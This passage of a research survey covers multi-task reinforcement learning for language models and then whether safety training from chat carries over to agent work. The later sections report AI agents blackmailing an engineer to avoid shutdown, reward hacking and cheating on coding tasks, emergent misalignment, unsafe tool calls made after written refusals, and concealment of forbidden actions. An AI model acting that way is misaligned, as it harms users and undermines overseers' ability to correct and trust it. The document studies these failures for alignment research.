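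The cosine between two tasks' gradients over the whole network can mislead, partly because agreement in one part of the network can cancel conflict in another. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is (1, 1) for mathematics and (1, −1) for questions. The gradients have the same sign for the first parameter and opposite signs for the second, but the cosine is zero because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. When the team compared the gradients in separate parts of the real network, they consistently agreed in some parts and consistently conflicted in others.

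A gradient also describes only the slope at the model's current position. After the mathematics stage, the model should be near a low point of its mathematics loss, where the ground is almost flat. Later training can still move it up a steep side. If later training shifts the parameters by δ, the loss changes by

$$\Delta L = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\bar{H}\,\delta$$

where g is the slope at the start and H̄ is the average curvature along the way. Suppose the slope is zero, the curvature is 100 for one parameter and 1 for another, and later training moves both by 0.1. The first change adds 0.5 to the loss and the second only 0.005. Undoing the first change alone would remove 99% of the damage.

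In the real model, training on questions changed 84% of the parameters by less than one ten-millionth. Training on different families mostly changed different neurons, but about two-thirds of the most active tenth of neurons were the same for mathematics and questions. A small change made for questions could therefore affect mathematics through the neurons they share. Creative writing shared less than half of its most active neurons with any other family.

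To test this explanation, the researchers reversed some of the changes from the question stage without further training. They chose neurons that were active on both tasks, had changed a lot, and had been pushed in opposite directions by the two tasks. Restoring 1.3% of the neurons recovered 20.4% of the lost mathematics performance, while restoring a random selection of the same size did not help. Restoring a larger selection, 9.8% of the units including parts of the attention layers, recovered 57.4% and lowered the score on questions by only 0.13 points.

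This shows that much of the damage was concentrated in a small part of the network, but not that the team had identified exactly which conflicts caused it. Choosing neurons by activity alone, with the same number from each layer, also recovered 20.4%. The evidence on curvature is mixed too. At the end of the mathematics stage, the loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as sharply in the direction of the larger selection as in random directions, but the curvature in that direction was negative by the end of question training.

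### Controlling each update

Two other studies from 2026 tried to prevent interference during training instead of repairing it afterwards. Like the first study, both combine checks with a model's judgement of open-ended responses:

| Study | Rewards from checks | Rewards from preferences or judgements |
|---|---|---|
| *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* | Mathematics, questions, code | Writing: a language model compares the response with a reference |
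| *CARE-RL* | Mathematics, instruction following | Chat: a generative reward model gives a score from 0 to 1 |
| *One Step, One Lead* | Mathematics, code, instruction following | Chat: a scalar reward model |

*CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026) trained models on instruction following, then chat, then mathematics, with 8,000 prompts for each. After each stage, the method records the main directions in which the parameters moved. In later stages, it multiplies movement along those directions by 1.2 and movement against them by 0.2, and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if a chat update would move the parameters 0.5 against a direction learned for instruction following and 1.0 in an unrelated direction, the method reduces the first to 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged.

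The study also introduced a reward model for chat. For each prompt, it selects either an overall judgement or a rubric, then applies the same standard to every response. The study trained it on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's assessments of 10,000 responses, so its scores reflect that model's judgement more directly than people's.

These are the results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters:

| Method | Mathematics | Chat | Instruction following | Average of eight tests |
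|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 | 41.4 |
| All families mixed | 60.1 | 43.3 | 35.9 | 47.8 |
| Sequence ending with chat | 60.3 | 44.9 | 35.3 | 48.3 |
| Sequence ending with mathematics | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 | 48.3 |
| MGS: mixed, with conflicting gradients adjusted in each part of the network | 61.9 | 45.0 | 36.6 | 49.3 |
| MOPD: sequence, with distillation from the best earlier checkpoints | 61.7 | 46.2 | 37.3 | 49.8 |
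| CARE-RL | 62.9 | 46.9 | 38.1 | 50.7 |

In the two plain sequences, chat and mathematics each scored higher when trained last. CARE-RL had the highest score in every column, but its control of updates may not explain its lead over MOPD. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the new reward model with a simpler judge, the average fell to 49.5, slightly below MOPD. With the new reward model but no update control, the average was 49.4. Each part alone therefore added about a point to the plain sequence's 48.3, and CARE-RL needed both to beat MOPD, the strongest alternative.

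In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) included mathematics, code, instruction following and chat in every batch, but gave one family extra weight at each step. The method chooses this family at random, but never the same one twice in a row. It also tries to stop successive updates from undoing each other. Suppose the last step lowered the probability of a token in a mathematics solution from 0.30 to 0.25. If mathematics now has the extra weight, the method slightly penalizes raising that probability again, although a strong reward can outweigh the penalty.

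The team tested the method on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Ordinary mixed training barely changed the average score, from 42.8 to 43.0, but lowered the code score from 33.1 to 26.0. The new method averaged 48.2, compared with 45.6 for MGS, and most of that lead came from a code score of 45.3. Instruction following fell from 21.0 to 19.3, and none of the methods tested kept it at its starting level.

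On a model with 8 billion parameters, the new method's advantage nearly disappeared. It averaged 37.4, while ordinary mixed training with a small KL penalty, a much simpler safeguard, averaged 37.0 and did better on three of the four families.

Without extra weight for one family, the penalty on reversals also reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's average to 18.2, well below the starting model's 22.4. The signal behind the penalty is weak. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues used each token's last change in probability to predict which tokens would rebound after the next update. Given one token that rebounded and one that did not, this method ranked the rebounding token higher about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

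### How NVIDIA and DeepSeek combine task families

NVIDIA's published recipes have moved from separate stages to mixed training, and then to training specialists from a shared model. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all task families at once was more stable than the company's earlier staged approach and led to less reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task well.

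Preference training still had its own stage, but its position varied even within one company. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes imitation, then mixed reinforcement learning, then RLHF. Nemotron 3 Super added the software-engineering stage before RLHF. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) instead puts RLHF before several stages of agent training.

In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), either a program or a reward model scores each of the larger model's responses from the start of reinforcement learning. After 120 steps, NVIDIA trains copies of this model as specialists. The specialists' tasks differ too much to share settings easily. For example, a single attempt at an agent task can take up to two hours.

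NVIDIA then combines the specialists into one student model through on-policy distillation, the technique that Su and colleagues used for reward models. There are two stages, with prompts divided as follows:

| Teacher | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent work | 35% | – |
| Reasoning | 25% | – |
| Conversation, trained mainly with RLHF | 20% | 30% |
| Using tools on images | 15% | 20% |
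| Visual reasoning | – | 20% |
| Video | – | 20% |
| Frozen copy of the student | 5% | 10% |

NVIDIA uses two stages because some skills improved within a few steps and then declined, while others took longer to improve. In the second stage, the teacher for agent and reasoning prompts is a frozen copy of the student from the end of the first stage. The copy provides no training signal while the student matches it, but if the student drifts, the signal moves it back toward the copy. This serves much the same purpose as the KL penalty in RLHF.

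Across both stages, about 27% of the prompts go to the conversation teacher. This is the clearest published indication of how much the distillation depends on preferences, but it does not measure their influence on the final model, because the student gets a signal for every token and responses vary greatly in length. The student also learns from preferences only indirectly, by moving its probabilities towards those of a teacher already trained with RLHF.

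The conversation teacher's reward comes from a generative reward model, which compares each response with a fixed reference response from Google's Gemma 4 31B and scores it on several criteria. The fixed reference holds all responses to a prompt to the same standard, but it may become less useful once the teacher's responses are regularly better. NVIDIA's smaller Lightning model is trained only with imitation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, without the specialists or distillation.

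*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar change. DeepSeek replaced the previous version's mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with distillation from specialists, which each learn first by imitation and then through GRPO with rewards suited to their subject. The company says that distillation largely avoids the losses caused by mixed training or by merging models' parameters directly, but its account of the method includes no direct comparison. The results for MOPD offer some support on a small scale, since adding distillation to sequential training raised the average from 48.3 to 49.8.

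NVIDIA's student learns from the probability of each token it generates. DeepSeek compares the probabilities that the student and the specialist teacher assign to every possible next token, because using only the chosen token made updates noisy and training often unstable. Comparing all the probabilities takes much more computation, but gives the student fuller information about what the teacher would have generated.

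DeepSeek has also stopped using scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the policy itself acts as a generative reward model, judging responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and writing together. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. However, the model may fail to detect its own mistakes. The same misjudgment may lead it to write a clichéd ending and score that ending as moving, and the few human annotations may not include a story that would correct the error.

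## Whether good conduct learned in conversation holds in agent work

An assistant that writes correct code and good summaries can still lie, help with a crime or go beyond its instructions. Developers train against this partly with preference data, most of which comes from chat. Bai and colleagues' harmlessness comparisons, for example, were all between written replies. Feedback from chat can teach bad conduct even in chat, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy. An assistant with tools can also send money or change records, so developers need to know whether what it learned about replies carries over to its actions. The tests of transfer from cybercrime to violence covered only written replies.

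### Refusing in words and acting through tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 384 harmful requests, once as plain chat and once with tools available. The tools came from finance, healthcare, education and law, and included one for changing a student's grade. A program marked tool calls as unsafe if, for example, they requested protected records or lacked a required approval.

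| Model | Requests refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Unsafe call after not refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The last column follows from the study's other published rates. It suggests that a refusal in chat is some evidence that a model will act safely, but often weak evidence. Qwen3-14B made an unsafe call for about half the requests it had refused in chat, not much lower than its rate for the requests it had accepted. Command R's low rates are less reassuring than they look, because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe.

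The tool version of a request made tools available and also named the ones to use, so some of the gap may come from this wording. With explicit safety reminders instead of neutral instructions, Gemma's rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal fell from 25% to 3%. Qwen's fell from 63% but was still 39%.

A model can refuse a harmful request in writing and still make the harmful tool call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found a written refusal alongside 34% of the harmful tool calls that seven open models made. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same behavior.

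Some good conduct does carry over from conversation to agent work. When Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, the models that kept using tools for harmless requests also made fewer unsafe tool calls. Their continued tool use matters because a model that stopped using tools altogether would also make fewer unsafe calls.

### Chat training after reward hacking

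Training for agent work can itself teach bad conduct. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model on documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, where cheating could earn the reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to the coding tasks, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment.

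The team then applied ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agent tasks. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had worked.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in a simpler setting. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on code with hidden security flaws, mixed with ordinary helpful chat, and then asked general questions such as how to make money quickly. When 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 25.0% when the prompt also asked for an answer laid out like code. With these code-style prompts, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the training examples were insecure code.

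In one experiment, researchers trained models on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat responses. Even after all 10,000, models could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the code data. The chat prompts came from Anthropic's preference dataset, but the models learned by imitating responses written by GPT-4.1, not from preferences. The experiment also tested only written answers, not the models' conduct as agents.

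Learning to cheat does not always lead to wider misconduct. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. It sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments but did not become broadly misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model had also learned from documents about cheating, which may be one reason for the different result.

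### Advice, documents and stories

Anthropic found the same gap between chat and agent work in its own assistant. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills had caused it, or safety training had never covered this kind of situation.

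They favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's training on conduct was standard RLHF on chat, without tools, and they argue that in an unfamiliar situation the model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Further reinforcement learning on harmlessness made a comparison model behave better, which counts against the first two explanations. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

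The team compared several remedies, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. They mainly measured how often a model chose the unethical option in fictional tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time before the extra training.

The team tried to fix this by training on similar cases. Claude generated thousands of dilemmas, and the team kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well. Training the model to imitate these responses lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting responses with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well, probably because its scores were a poor measure of conduct in such situations.

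Training on responses that explained the assistant's ethical reasons worked much better. To produce them, the team gave Claude extra instructions, such as to be transparent and respect established rules, then removed those instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

Next, the team trained the model on ordinary chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The assistant has no tools and nothing at stake. These chats lowered the rate about as much as the larger set of similar cases did, with 3 million tokens of training data instead of 85 million.

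The quality of the advice mattered more than the change of setting. Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should act and why. Training on the advice chats without that rewriting left the rate at 19%, hardly better than no extra training.

Anthropic also trained models on text that contained no conversations to imitate. Some of it discussed the constitution, and some told stories about AI characters behaving well. Many of the stories concerned ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. In one experiment, training on both kinds of text reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

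These methods differ in whether they use preferences and in how well they did on separate audits, in which an automated system looked for many kinds of misconduct:

| Training | Uses preferences? | Fictional tests | Separate audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases like the tests | No | 22% to 15% | No reduction in misconduct |
| Cases like the tests, with reasons | No | 22% to about 1% | Worse than advice chats |
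| Advice chats | No | 22% to about 1% | Best result |
| Constitution documents and stories | No | Blackmail: 65% to 19% | Improved when documents were combined with chat training |

The blackmail figures came from a different starting point, so they can't be compared with the other rows. Preferences were used only in the original chat training, which didn't prevent the problem, and in the reward model that selected responses, which did worse than a simpler filter. The successful methods rely on imitation or on learning from documents. The results are therefore better evidence about which examples teach conduct well than about whether human comparisons could have taught it.

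Claude Sonnet 4.5, a finished model, followed the same pattern. Its training included cases like the tests, and it almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those cases.

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the chat environments used for reinforcement learning on harmlessness, the closest of their methods to RLHF. They added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools, although the tools did not help with the requests. Models trained on a mixture including these environments improved faster on the fictional tests. The gain was small, but it suggests that developers can make chat training carry over better to agent work without building full agent tasks.

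Two other studies also found that training on conduct can carry over. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before the usual training on examples. Two models trained on the same examples could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents developed training methods against ten kinds of misconduct, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked in multi-turn audits and on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for.

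### Why others expect less

Experience with newer models has been less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the Anthropic team studying models' internal workings thinks alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions attacks by AI systems, including Claude, on real people's computers, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

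This assessment is compatible with the May results, which include a clear case of poor generalisation. Training on similar cases improved performance on the fictional tests but not on the audits. The successes came from experiments on older models and from automated audits of a limited set of failures. Kutasov and colleagues also do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. A model could therefore learn good principles from advice and documents, then learn to break them when it is trained for agent work.

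Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this possibility on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They taught it a short constitution with rules to avoid harm, be honest and never cheat on an evaluation, along with two easily measured preferences about cheese and America. The training used documents, examples and reinforcement learning, but no human preferences. Another model judged whether each answer followed the constitution.

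The trained models cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks, such as composing a thank-you note when the prompt revealed a flaw in the scoring, but about as often on multi-step software tasks. In the blackmail-style tests, two of the three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third did so about as often.

In one experiment, the team then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for breaking the rules by answering harmful requests put in an unusual form. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%, while the models that had learned the constitution did so for 60%. After 120 steps, there was little difference between them. Models that had learned a constitution without the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so the rule itself does not explain the delay.

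In another experiment, the models worked in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of separate tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The models with the constitution also learned to cheat on coding tasks, but their good conduct in text persisted, as they still cheated less than the original on the short writing tasks.

Explaining the reasons for the rules made little difference in this study, which seems to contradict Kutasov and colleagues. But the reasons were very different from a careful discussion of why blackmail would be wrong. One version of the constitution gave no reasons, another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived them from America's interests. The model was also probably much smaller than Claude, and in the main experiments it faced rewards for breaking its rules.

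Later training does less harm when it does not reward misconduct directly. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) studied legitimate but incomplete requests, where an agent can do damage by guessing what the user meant. Models trained to act more safely in these tasks kept 84% of the gain in safety after further training to be more helpful. Because these models learned safety in agent work, the result supports safety training there but does not show that safety learned in chat would last as well.

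To reconcile the two views fully, researchers would need to give current models the advice, documents and stories, put them through a full programme of agent training, then test them on long tasks unlike any they had seen. If the May methods still worked, Lindsey's assessment would apply mainly to weaker forms of training.

### Different conduct in different settings

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, offer one explanation of how a model can do well on the tasks it trains on and badly elsewhere. They treat the model as a mixture of several policies, each of which may behave differently in different settings:

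$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x)$$

Here $w_i$ is the probability of using policy i. Training may change these weights without changing the policies. In that case, it increases the weights of the policies that earn the most reward on the training tasks, regardless of how they behave on other tasks.

Researchers trained a small Gemma model to imitate two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. After this stage, the model was right on 40% of each kind. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone raised its accuracy on them to 63% and lowered its accuracy on B questions to zero, because the model now always answered as Alice. It still had the knowledge needed to answer B questions. The same collapse happened when the researchers replaced the labels with two real sets of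 questions, one on reading comprehension and one on science.

The mathematics also shows why chat training may fail to select good conduct in agent work. In an idealised version, training pushes a policy's weight up or down according to

$$w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the policy's average reward and $\bar r$ is the average for the whole mixture. Suppose one policy behaves well everywhere and has a weight of 0.3, another behaves well only in chat and has a weight of 0.5, and a third behaves badly everywhere and has a weight of 0.2. If good conduct earns 1 and bad conduct 0, training on chat gives an average of 0.8. The first policy gets a push of 0.06 and the second a push of 0.10. Both earn full reward, but the one that behaves well only in chat started ahead, and its lead grows.

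If a fifth of the prompts came from agent work, the second policy would earn only 0.8. The average would then be 0.7, and the pushes would be 0.09 for the first policy and 0.05 for the second. Even a minority of agent tasks can therefore make training favour the better policy, provided that good conduct in those tasks earns a higher reward.

The researchers deliberately built these policies into the model and call the set-up artificial. Policies in real models may not be so clearly separated, and nobody has shown that this mechanism caused the failures in Claude or in MacDiarmid and colleagues' model.

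Adding new tasks to training may also fix only the situations those tasks cover. In another experiment, the team labelled questions with years and built policies that stopped answering after 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on questions labelled 2025 made the model answer those, and further training on questions labelled 2026 made it answer those too. After both rounds, it still refused every question labelled 2027.
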